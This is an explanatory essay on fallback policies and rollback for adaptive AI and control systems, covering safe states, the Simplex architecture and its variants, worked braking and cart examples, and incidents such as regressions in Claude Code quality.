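# Fallback policies and rollback for deployed AI systems that learn or change

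## What fallback and rollback mean for a system that changes

A fallback policy is the rule or controller that takes over when operators no longer trust the system that normally runs. Rollback means replacing the running version of a system with an earlier one. Engineers relied on both long before modern AI, in spacecraft, industrial plants and web services. They matter for AI because many deployed AI systems are adaptive, meaning that their behaviour changes after release through learning, memory, or the developer's updates to the model, prompts or settings. A coding assistant that learns nothing from its users is still adaptive if its developer rewrites its instructions every few weeks.

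An adaptive system can pass its tests and go wrong a month later. Its operators then need something to revert to and a reason to believe that it is safe, and the reason is usually harder to find.

### Taking over and going back

A fallback changes who or what is in control now, while a rollback changes which version of the system runs. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) describes an automated car with a separate emergency-stop system, Safe Halt, which follows an emergency path and speed profile supplied by the normal driving software. If normal driving fails and Safe Halt takes over, that is a fallback, and the faulty driving software is still installed when the car has stopped. If the manufacturer then reinstalls last month's software across the fleet, that is a rollback, which is too slow to help a car that is about to crash.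 Spacecraft operators prepare for both, with a safe mode on board for emergencies and, under the SPARTA security guidance, at least two previous versions of all spacecraft software on the ground.

Software engineers also distinguish fallback from failover. Ewerlöf, who writes on software reliability, explains that failover moves the work to another system of the same type, while fallback moves it to a different type of system that keeps the essential function going. The distinction matters for AI because a second copy of a model can take over when a machine breaks, but it will misbehave in the same way as the first.

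Rolling back can also fail even when both versions are sound. In AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri gives the example of an update that starts compressing data before writing it to disk. Once the new version has written compressed files, the old version cannot read them, and rolling back breaks the service. Amazon engineers therefore rehearse the rollback by installing the new version on about half of a test fleet, then on all of it, then returning to the old one, watching for errors at every stage.

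### Safe states and known safe configurations

A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay for some time without causing harm. Stolte and colleagues define it as one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition allows for some risk, since risk is never zero, but it excludes some states that look safe. For example, a car that has pulled over after a fault is in what driving standards call a minimal risk condition, but Stolte and colleagues point out that the risk may still be unacceptably high.

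According to a technical report from the standards body ISO, which IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* reproduces for the drilling industry, some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process, and a state that is safe for one function may make an accident more likely for another. For example, a chatbot that refuses every medical question recommends no dangerous doses, but it also fails to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

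A known safe configuration is a version, mode or controller for which there is stated evidence of safety, under stated conditions. The term applies to the system rather than its situation, so a parked car may be in a safe state, while the software build that parked it is at best a known safe configuration. In practice, it is easier to establish that a configuration is known than that it is safe. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organizations in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) to keep previous versions of their baseline configuration "to support rollback", including hardware, software, firmware, configuration files and documentation. A baseline in this sense is a specification that people have documented, reviewed and agreed on, which does not by itself show that it is safe. NIST addresses safety in a separate control on failing to a known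 state, where a known *safe* state is one that helps to prevent injury or destruction of property.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A gas hob that cuts off its gas when the flame goes out is fail-safe because it stops, which is harmless. A car engine with a limp-home mode is fail-operational in the broad sense because it keeps running after a fault, letting the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

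Definitions of "fail-operational" vary. Stolte and colleagues reserve it for systems that keep their full performance after a fault, and they call limp-home mode "fail-degraded". The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom they cite, requires only "a minimal level of service". The US government's NIST glossary defines another term, "fail soft", as shutting down only the affected functions that are non-essential. Kopetz's broad sense fits AI systems best, since reverting nearly always loses some capability.

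A label such as "fail-safe" holds only for the faults that somebody has considered. Stolte and colleagues tie each label to a specific combination of faults, and note that a single uncovered combination can invalidate a label for the whole system. The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In their steering example, two electric motors turn the wheels, and one goes limp after a fault. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole keeps its full performance if the other motor can supply all the torque, and is degraded if that motor can supply only part of the torque but still enough to drive safely. The boundary can matter in a similar way for a safety classifier, a model that screens a chatbot's requests or answers. If the classifier switches itself off after an error, it may be harmless as a component, but the chatbot then runs unscreened.

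### What can change

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent's configuration into six parts: the model, the prompts and policies, the persistent memory, the tools, the orchestration logic that sequences its steps, and the governance constraints such as permissions. Any of the other five can change, and alter the agent's behaviour, while the model stays fixed. A product with many users has a slightly longer list of parts.

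| What can change | Example | What going back takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new round of training | An earlier checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights |
| System prompt | One new line of standing instructions | The old text |
| Default settings | How long the model reasons before it answers | The old value |
| Memory | Notes that an agent keeps between sessions | A snapshot from before the damage |
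| Tools | A new interface or a new permission | The old tool versions, if they still exist |
| Safety classifiers | A stricter or looser threshold | The old filter, matched to the model it screened |
| Serving code | Caching, routing, session handling | An old build that can read the newer data |
| Users and data | New uses, new documents, new attacks | Nothing the operator controls |

Restoring the weights alone may therefore restore very little of a system's earlier behavior. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut long waits. On March 26, it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any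 session left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the assistant kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited how much the model wrote between tool calls. Anthropic reversed or fixed the three changes separately, on April 7, 10 and 20.

None of them changed the weights. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in a note on the post that the models "were not to blame", and Anthropic found that its API, through which other developers reach the same models, was unaffected. Suppose an operator had blamed Opus 4.7, released on April 16, and gone back to Opus 4.6. The prompt line would have stayed in place, and when Anthropic later tested that line on a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models. Anthropic fixed that fault by removing the line and kept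 the new model.

Memory needs its own rollback, because an agent that stored a false note last week will still read it after its weights are restored to last month's version. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves versions of an agent's whole memory and can return the agent to any of them. A commercial feature in Google's Vertex AI does this only for single memory entries. According to Lonkar, a complete recovery package may include the prior configuration, tool and API versions, feature flags, routing state, information on whether the old version can read the current memory, and the steps for migrating that memory. Even a complete package restores only the configuration and cannot recall emails the agent has already sent.

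### Why "it worked before" is weak evidence

Even if operators can restore everything on their side, the old version may not work as well as it did before. They usually roll back because the old version worked, and its time in real use is some evidence in its favour that a new version lacks. But a month without problems shows only how the system handled that month's inputs. A learning system's behaviour depends on its inputs, which shift, and any set of tests covers few of them.

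In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of AI control in telecommunication networks, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) observe that a model may perform very well in validation and become unreliable once traffic, users or network layout change. They consider an approval valid only while its assumptions hold, so whoever grants one should also ask how long it will last and which changes should reopen it. They are discussing single control decisions, but I see no reason why the same shouldn't apply to whole versions of a model, since the previous version was also approved under earlier conditions.

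Tests can miss problems even when conditions haven't shifted. Anthropic's prompt line showed no regressions in several weeks of internal testing. The session bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, partly because it appeared only in stale sessions. If the last good version passed the same kind of tests as the bad one, its test results deserve no more trust than the bad version's.

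There is also a problem of slow drift. Developers often compare a new version with a recent reference version and tolerate a small loss on abilities they want to protect. Lonkar works out what this permits when the reference itself changes over time. Let Q(A) be the score of the current version A on some protected ability and Q(A₀) the score of the original reference. If developers have replaced the reference k times, allowing losses of ρ₁ to ρₖ, and allow the current version a loss of ε against the latest reference, then the tests support only this much:

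Q(A) − Q(A₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ)

If each new version may score up to two points below the one it replaces, then after five replacements an approved version may score ten points below the original. Adding the losses this way works only if every comparison uses the same metric and the same mix of tasks. Once the users change, the losses no longer simply add up.

The grader may also be at fault. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidate updates, each with an even chance of being harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, the automatic grader overrated updates by 0.25 on average, and acceptance required an improvement of 0.05. A gate that relied on the grader's scores without checking them accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. The other three probably contained no harmful updates, since chance alone predicts about three such campaigns. A gate that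 first measured the grader's bias against a reference procedure accepted no harmful updates. The result of this synthetic experiment follows almost directly from its settings, because the grader would score a harmful update as a 0.15 improvement on average, which is above the threshold. Still, if a grader that overrates updates approved the faulty version, it may well have approved the earlier version too.

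### The three parts of a safety claim

A claim that something is safe to revert to must state which configuration is safe, under which conditions, and on what evidence. Safety engineers already work this way. The glossary of ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Similarly, under NIST's control on failing to a known state, the organization specifies the types of failure, the components, the state to fail to and the information to preserve.

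The claim "Opus 4.6 was fine" leaves out nearly everything an operator would need to tell when it had stopped applying. A usable claim would include the model, its prompt, its default effort setting and the build of the software around it. It would also include the kinds of session covered, the evaluations this configuration passed, and when it passed them.

### Five answers and four questions

Engineers and AI developers have five main options for what a system should revert to. The first is a simple controller proved safe in advance. In the Simplex architecture, as Belter and Głąbowski summarize it, this baseline controller is paired with a more capable advanced controller and takes over when behaviour becomes unsafe. The second, more flexible option is to check a backup while the system runs and let the advanced controller act only as long as a safe way out remains. The third, favoured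 by spacecraft designers, is a minimal survival mode that keeps essential functions running and waits for help; some medical devices need a version of this that never stops working. The fourth, used by software companies, is to return to the previous version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back a GPT-4o update. The fifth is for an AI developer to send requests to an older model whose behaviour it knows better.

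These answers differ on four questions. The first is whether a safe state exists, since shutting down is safe for a gas hob but not for an aircraft in flight. The second is how quickly the fallback takes effect. An onboard controller can take over at once, while a rollback may wait days for someone to notice the fault. The third is whether reverting undoes the harm, which depends on what the system has already done to the world outside it. The fourth is whether the fallback itself will work when needed. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* warns that fallback strategies can cause more problems than they fix and that a bad one can take years to show its effects.

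## A simple controller proved safe in advance

A fallback is unreliable if its faults can go unnoticed for years. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed making the fallback simple enough that engineers can prove in advance what it will do. This idea underlies the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system. That controller can be as complicated as its designers like, and can even contain mistakes, as long as the simple one takes over in time.

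Sha (1998), in *Dependable system upgrade*, argued that industry invents technology far faster than it adopts it, and that engineers should therefore work on making it less risky to add new technology to running systems. He showed that operators can replace real-time control software without stopping it if a second controller, which meets only the critical requirements, stands by. In the same year, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a plasma process used in making semiconductors. Sha's group later put an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving cart, on the web. Visitors could upload their own control software, bugs included, and the laboratory's system took back control before the rod fell. Operators of an adaptive AI system face much the same problem, because they too keep installing software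 that nobody has fully checked.

### One simple backup or three equal versions

Engineers already had another way to guard against faulty software, called N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. Sha (2001) asked whether this diversity really makes software more robust. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides named after Sha's paper, lists the three postulates behind his answer. Complexity breeds bugs. The first bugs are cheap to find and the last ones expensive. And all budgets are finite, so two teams cannot both have all the money. A simple formula fits these postulates:

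R(t) = exp(−kCt/E)

R(t) is the probability that the software runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the development effort, and k is a constant. Complexity here means the number of steps needed to verify the program, which has little to do with how long the program takes to run.

If three teams share the budget, each version gets E/3 and fails at three times the rate. If each of these versions has reliability r and they fail independently, a majority vote gives the right answer with probability 3r² − 2r³, the chance that at least two of the three work. An exercise in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's own, uses a component with a mean time to failure of ten years. The table applies the formula to that component, with the same total budget in each row.

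| How the budget is spent | Still working after 1 year | Still working after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% | 22.3% |
| Three equal versions that vote | 83.3% | 0.04% |
| Half on the full version, half on a backup with a tenth of the complexity | 99.6% | 75.4% |

In the last row, the system counts as working even when only the backup works, and the switch between the two controllers is assumed to be perfect. Even so, the difference is large, and almost all of it comes from the backup's low complexity.

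The case against voting is weaker than the table suggests. Under this model, three versions are more reliable than one once a single version would be more than about 96% reliable, and aircraft software has to be far more reliable than that. Foo is therefore right that a single version beats three "nearly all the time", while Tröger (2014), in *Software Dependability*, is wrong to tell students that it always does. But the advantage of three versions depends on their failing independently. Tröger recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which graduate students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. A million random tests showed that about half of all the faults involved two or more versions, often because the students had misunderstood the same piece of geometry or numerical analysis. In another experiment, six teams wrote aircraft landing software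 in six programming languages, and only one identical fault turned up. Shared faults can therefore be rare, but it is hard to know in advance how many there will be.

The simple backup also does better than voting when reliability is high. If a single version would be 99% reliable, the formula gives about one failure in 390 missions for three voting versions and about one in 25,000 for the version with a simple backup. The backup figure also assumes that failures are independent, but engineers can check a simple program thoroughly enough to have some grounds for assuming this.

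The formula does not show how much this design depends on the switch. If the switch catches only half of the main version's failures, the one-year figure in the last row of the table drops from 99.6% to 90.8%, about what a single version achieves with no backup.

### Separating what is critical from what is desirable

A simple backup is possible only if the critical requirements are simpler than the full list. With power steering, for example, the driver must always be able to steer, but steering with little effort is merely desirable, so a mechanical linkage is enough as the backup. The University of Illinois slides also describe a student, Joe, who has to write a sorting program. He is sure he can write bubble sort, which is slow, but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. He gets a B for a slow answer and an F for a wrong one. Sha's solution, as Foo reports it, is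 to run quicksort first and pass its output to bubble sort. If quicksort worked, bubble sort has almost nothing left to do, and if it failed, bubble sort corrects the order. This works only if the faulty quicksort cannot lose or alter items, because bubble sort cannot restore them.

Sha's large-scale example is the Boeing 777. Its hardware uses ordinary redundancy. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, by the Boeing engineer Yeh (1998), describes triple redundancy for computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Foo adds that each of the three computing channels contains three different makes of processor. The control software instead pairs a sophisticated new primary controller with a secondary one based on that of the older Boeing 747. An old controller counts as simple in Sha's sense even if it is long, because reusing it adds no new complexity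 for engineers to verify, although its track record comes from a different aircraft.

The 777 is a good example of a simple backup but a weaker example of Simplex switching, because it switches when it loses an input, whereas a Simplex system switches based on where the machine is heading. According to the aviation journal Air Facts, the aircraft drops into its secondary mode after a problem such as unreliable air data, and the flight computers then process the old or remaining data in a simplified way.

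### The three parts and the switching rule

The advanced controller may be a neural network, and it may use a commercial operating system and standard industrial hardware. Sha wants the opposite for the baseline controller: a well-understood control law that gives up performance for stability, on a bare operating system and simple fault-tolerant hardware. Tröger notes that dependence may run in one direction only. The advanced controller can use the baseline controller's output, but the baseline controller must never need anything from the advanced one. (Two later designs, Neural Simplex and Black-Box Simplex, respectively retrain the advanced controller after a switch and do without the proof of the baseline controller.)

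The decision module chooses between the two controllers. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a version in which both controllers compute a command in every cycle, and the module forwards one of the two commands to the motors or brakes. If the module picks the baseline controller, that controller steers the machine from its current state towards a good one, which engineers call forward recovery. Rollback is backward recovery, which returns a system to an earlier state, and this can't be done with the position of a moving car.

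The switch to the baseline controller has to happen before the machine reaches a safety limit, because by then it is too late. Crenshaw gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, which is safe now but will not be in a second. The switching rule therefore has to depend on what the baseline controller can still do. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call a state recoverable if the baseline controller can take over from it and keep the machine safe from then on. They set no time limit because nobody knows in advance how long the controller will need to overcome the machine's momentum. The set of all recoverable states, called the recoverable region, is smaller than the set of safe states, because a state can be safe but not recoverable, as may be true of Crenshaw's car.

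Yang and colleagues spell out the switching rule for a decision module that runs a check at fixed intervals:

1. The module reads the machine's current state and the command that the advanced controller has just issued.
2. It computes every state that the machine could pass through under that command before the next check, and every state that it could be in when the next check comes.
3. If any state on the way is unsafe, the baseline controller takes over now.
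4. If any state at the next check would lie outside the recoverable region, the baseline controller also takes over now.
5. Otherwise the advanced controller keeps control for one more interval.

A short induction proves that this works. The machine starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the advanced controller keeps control only if the next interval is safe and ends in another recoverable state. So the machine is in a recoverable state at every check, and the baseline controller can still keep it safe whenever the module has to switch.

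This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so developers could retrain it every night, or replace it with something nobody understands, without redoing the proof. That is the best reason to want this architecture for a system that learns.

### A worked example: when to brake

For example, a car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s. Its baseline controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and the decision module runs a check every 0.1 seconds. Braking to a stop from speed v at deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

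The module must switch before the gap shrinks to 40 metres, because the advanced controller may do something unhelpful before the next check. Suppose the worst it can do is accelerate at 2 m/s². In 0.1 seconds the car then covers 2.0 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs 20.2²/10 = 40.8 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch as soon as the gap is under about 42.8 metres.

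At 45 metres from the obstacle, the advanced controller can keep driving the car. At 41 metres, the car can still avoid a collision, but only if it brakes immediately. At 39 metres, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent a collision.

The rule can be a little less strict if the decision module reads the advanced controller's actual command. If that command will only hold the car's speed until the next check, the threshold falls to 42.0 metres. Checking less often makes the rule much stricter. With one check per second, the car could cover 21 metres and reach 22 m/s before the next check, and the threshold would rise to 69.4 metres. A slow decision module therefore reduces performance even if it makes no mistakes, because the car has to start braking much earlier.

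### Finding the recoverable region

Engineers can calculate the braking car's recoverable region with school physics. It is every combination of gap and speed where the gap is at least v²/10. A machine with many interacting variables has no such formula, so engineers have to search for a recoverable region.

Engineers begin with the limits that the machine must stay within, such as a maximum engine speed or the end of a track. They must be able to write each limit as an inequality. This is routine for engine speed but an open problem for a general-purpose AI's answers. Together the limits enclose a many-sided region of allowed states. The set-point, the state in which the machine should settle, lies inside this region.

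The search is for a kind of bowl. A marble that loses energy as it rolls around in a bowl can never climb above the height at which it started, so if the rim is higher than that, it stays in. A Lyapunov function plays the part of height. It gives each state a single number that is zero at the set-point and positive everywhere else, and that keeps falling while the baseline controller is in charge. If engineers find such a function, then every state below a given height will stay below it. The standard choice is

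V(x) = x'Px

where x is the list of the machine's deviations from its set-point, x' is the same list written as a row, and P is a table of numbers, a matrix, that sets the bowl's shape. All the states with V(x) below some value c form an ellipse, or with more variables an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid fits inside the limits, everything in it is recoverable. Sha uses its boundary as the basis of the switching rule.

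Suppose the machine under its baseline controller follows the linear equation dx/dt = Ax. Then V changes at the rate x'(A'P + PA)x. P must make this rate negative and V positive for every x except zero. Although V is quadratic in x, both conditions are linear in the entries of P. They are called linear matrix inequalities, and standard software solves them efficiently. Among the matrices that qualify, the software picks the one with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits.

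Suppose a cart is p metres from the middle of a track and moving at s metres per second, and the track ends one metre either side of the middle. The baseline controller gives the cart an acceleration of −p − s, which pulls it to the middle and damps its motion. One Lyapunov function for this system is V = 1.5p² + ps + s². It changes at the rate −(p² + s²), so V falls until the cart rests at the middle. The largest ellipse given by this function that fits on the track is V ≤ 1.25. A cart at 0.9 metres moving inwards at 0.4 m/s is inside the ellipse, with V = 1.02. If it were moving outwards at the same speed, V would be 1.74, and the decision module would already have taken control away from the advanced controller.

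In fact the baseline controller would stop that second cart at about 0.97 metres, just short of the end. The ellipse is conservative. Every state inside it is recoverable, but so are some outside it. Foo argues that this should not restrict the advanced controller too much, because the baseline controller, which engineers design for stability, usually has the larger stable region. That may hold for many machines, but the ellipse can still exclude many recoverable states. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), Bak, Johnson and colleagues combined the older methods with calculations made while the system runs, which more than doubled the region they could verify for a pendulum.

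Ellipsoids also work only for linear machines that come to rest at a set-point. Yang and colleagues study a water tank that meets neither condition. A pump fills it, water leaks out, a valve opens and drains it, and the cycle begins again, so the level never settles. For such machines they replace the Lyapunov function with a barrier certificate, a function B that is positive for every unsafe state and zero or negative for every starting state. Under the baseline controller, B must never rise while the machine stays in one mode, and a sudden change of mode, such as the pump switching off, must never take B from zero or negative to positive. The machine then cannot reach an unsafe state from any starting state.

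Computers can find barrier certificates for many machines whose equations are polynomials. A solver looks for coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares, which can never be negative. The solver that Yang and colleagues used sometimes returns wrong answers, so they also used the logic solver Z3 to search for any state that breaks the conditions. A computer can instead explore the machine's possible states directly. This works for more kinds of machine, but the amount of computation tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

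### Landing an F-16

The best-known attempt to apply this mathematics to a large machine is a case study that Danbing Seto, Enrique Ferreira and Theodore Marz wrote in 2000 for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They used linear matrix inequalities to develop a baseline controller for landing an F-16 fighter automatically. Crenshaw lists the controller among the demonstrations of Simplex, along with the pendulum and a model submarine in a water tank. Landing is a much harder test than a pendulum because a baseline controller that takes over on the approach has to keep the aircraft flying at low speed, close to the ground, while somebody works out what went wrong.

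The study is evidence that engineers can use these tools to design a baseline controller for a real type of aircraft. How far the guarantee extends depends on the model, because the method needs linear equations and an F-16's motion is nonlinear. Heidlauf et al., in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, get linear equations by first finding a trim condition, meaning steady flight in which the forces balance. They then split the aircraft's motion into two linear models, one for climbing and pitching and one for rolling and turning, on the grounds that the terms linking the two are negligible. These models are most accurate near trim, so a proof built on them gives little assurance about an aircraft that a gust has thrown far from trim, which may be when the advanced controller fails.

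### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on four assumptions that it cannot verify, and the F-16's linear model is an example of one. The braking car shows roughly how much each one matters.

**The proof assumes that the model of the machine is correct.** Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model. The module switches at 42.8 metres, as designed, and the car hits the wall at 7.6 m/s, or about 27 km/h. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) concede in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex may fail in this way, because physical damage can change how a machine behaves and so invalidate the region that engineers computed for it. One of their examples is a pendulum cart whose damaged wheel causes more friction than the model allows for.

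Their remedy is a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model. This gives the decision module a second reason to switch to the baseline controller, besides the state reaching the edge of the recoverable region. The baseline controller is also designed to tolerate some damage. But they must assume that the damage stays within known bounds and that failures do not follow one another too quickly, so the guarantee still depends on a model, though one that allows for some damage. Foo notes that for some chemical plants no precise model exists, and engineers may have to map the recoverable region by experiment. That map may be usable, but it has the weaknesses of any test evidence and is no longer a proof.

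**The proof assumes that the sensors are right.** If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too long, the module switches when the true gap is 37.8 metres, and the car hits the wall at 4.7 m/s. Crenshaw says that Simplex could not have kept the early pendulum upright with a faulty sensor. Wang and colleagues assume that sensors don't fail even in their more robust version, and Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware throughout.

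Crenshaw had seen the problem first-hand. Small cars in the laboratory where she worked navigated by an overhead camera and sometimes collided because the vision software misjudged their positions. She rebuilt that software as a Simplex system of its own. The new version reported positions correctly at least 99% of the time and gave a confidence level, so that other components could stop any car whose position was in doubt. The repair is sensible, but it depends on the cars always being able to stop.

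**The machine starts inside the recoverable region.** The proof works by induction, so it needs a safe first step. If the system switches on when the car is already 30 metres from the wall, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s even if the baseline controller brakes perfectly. Wang and colleagues likewise require the state to be inside the baseline controller's region at every switch. Designers can usually arrange a safe start, but if a pedestrian then steps out 30 metres ahead, the car is no longer in the recoverable region. The proof covers this case only if the model included pedestrians.

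The safety guarantee assumes that the decision module is correct and on time. If the module freezes for one second just before it would have switched, while the advanced controller is accelerating, the car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s in that second. It then hits the wall at 16.3 m/s, the worst result of the four cases. Because of this risk, Wang and colleagues require engineers to verify the decision module as strictly as the baseline controller.

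This is easy for the braking car, whose decision module is a single inequality. For larger machines, the module has to compute all the states the machine might reach, and finish before the next check. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that has done this for a system with 30 dimensions. Designers can avoid the calculation by storing the answers in a table beforehand, but each entry has to cover many states and be based on the worst of them, which brings back the unnecessary switches. Otherwise they must verify fairly elaborate real-time software, and Sha's first postulate, that complexity breeds bugs, applies to the decision module too.

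## A backup checked while the system runs

The original Simplex architecture needs a proved baseline controller and a map of its recoverable region before the machine starts, and both take a lot of work to produce when the machine has many variables. Much of that work is wasted, because the proof has to cover every state the machine could be in, and the machine will visit very few of them. The alternative is to check safety during operation, and only for the machine's current state.

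*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) estimates how much less checking is needed at runtime. If engineers check a safety condition on a grid with 100 points along each of six variables, they have to check a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. This somewhat overstates the reduction, because nobody knows the path in advance and the monitor has to check a whole region around it, but that region is usually small over a second or two.

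Learned controllers make the problem worse. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write that formal verification has severe scaling problems when applied directly to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and some newer robots. They propose putting a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller around such a model. Black-Box Simplex does not require the safe controller to be verified either.

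### A stored plan instead of a proved controller

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, change the baseline controller's role so that it produces a plan at every step. The plan is a sequence of commands that starts with the advanced controller's proposed next command and should end in a safe state. A car might end up parked at the roadside and a drone on the nearest landing site. A group of aircraft cannot stop, so they might fly in circles that never cross until a human steps in.

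Each step then runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds more commands to it to make a complete plan.
3. The decision module works out where this plan would take the machine. The plan passes if every state on the way is safe and the machine could repeat the last command forever without harm.
4. A plan that passes replaces the one in store. If the plan fails, or the check runs out of time, the old plan stays.
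5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

If the model of the machine predicts exactly one future, the check in step 3 is a simulation. If the model includes uncertainty, the check is a reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the machine could reach.

The braking car from the previous section shows how this works. It is travelling at 20 m/s, 43 metres from a wall, and the advanced controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The baseline controller completes the plan with full braking at 5 m/s². The car would need 42.8 metres to stop, so the plan passes. The car accelerates and keeps the rest of the plan, braking to a stop, as its backup. A tenth of a second later, the gap is just under 41 metres and the advanced controller calls for the same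 acceleration again. The new plan would need 43.6 metres, so it fails, and the car carries out the stored plan and stops 19 centimetres from the wall.

Suppose the baseline controller has a bug and plans to accelerate where it should brake. That plan fails the check too, and the car stops in the same place. Neither controller needs a proof, because the system starts with a stored safe plan and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. The machine therefore never acts on an unchecked plan.

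A decision module that rejected everything would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the advanced controller keeps full control. A safe plan must still exist after each of its commands, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. A poor baseline controller thus causes the machine to override the advanced controller more often, but doesn't make it less safe.

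### What engineers still have to trust

As in the original Simplex, the guarantee depends on the decision module, the model of the machine and the sensors. It also depends on the first stored plan, which is often easy to supply. Robots that start at rest can stay still, and in the aircraft tests the first plan was to fly in clockwise circles forever.

Engineers must also prevent a faulty controller from crashing the computer that runs the decision module. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this separation on a single chip, for a Simplex system with a conventional safe controller. The neural network runs under Linux, the safety functions run in a second domain, and a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath both operating systems, keeps the two apart. They tested the system on a rover driving down a corridor. In a simulated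 attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the second domain capped the speed near walls, and the rover reached the end without a safety stop. The separation took a lot of work because the team had to assign each sensor and port to one domain or the other, and they needed several attempts to get this right.

### Robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in two simulations. In one, twelve robots started on a circle and each headed for the opposite side, so they all converged on the middle. A plan passed only if it kept the robots apart and ended with them moving in straight lines that never crossed. The decision module rejected ten plans. All twelve robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

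The other simulation used F-16s flying at each other across a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew with these networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with the minimum separation set at 1,500 feet, kept the three at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

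Black-Box Simplex also avoided unnecessary caution. With four aircraft, the networks alone sent them on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their routes.

The fifteen-aircraft model has 240 variables and nonlinear equations, so a proof in advance would be very hard. The decision module instead checked the aircraft plans by simulation, but the simulation included no wind or sensor error, so a six-inch margin in it is no evidence of what would happen in real flight.

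### Retraining the main controller after a mistake

Black-Box Simplex returns control to the advanced controller as soon as one of its commands leads to a plan that passes. The advanced controller learns nothing in the meantime, so it may make the same mistake again. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) address this by retraining the advanced controller, which in their system is a neural network. They keep a baseline controller that engineers have certified beforehand.

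The baseline controller takes over when the network proposes a command from which the baseline controller could not recover. The network then keeps computing commands in shadow mode, which means they do not reach the machine. A simulator computes where each command would have led, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the network according to numerical rewards, heavily penalizes any command that would have been unrecoverable.

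The network regains control when, in simulation, it runs for a set time without triggering another switch, or when the machine is far enough inside the recoverable region. Either condition also prevents rapid switching back and forth. Handing control back too early is inefficient but not dangerous, because the decision module still checks every command.

One case study is a simulated rover that has to reach a target among twelve obstacles. The baseline controller took over 456 times in 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 new starting positions without its backup.

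| Outcome of 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 steps | After 50,000 steps | After 71,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

The network became safer but slower at first, and only later improved in both safety and performance. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 steps of retraining, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations the rover actually meets.

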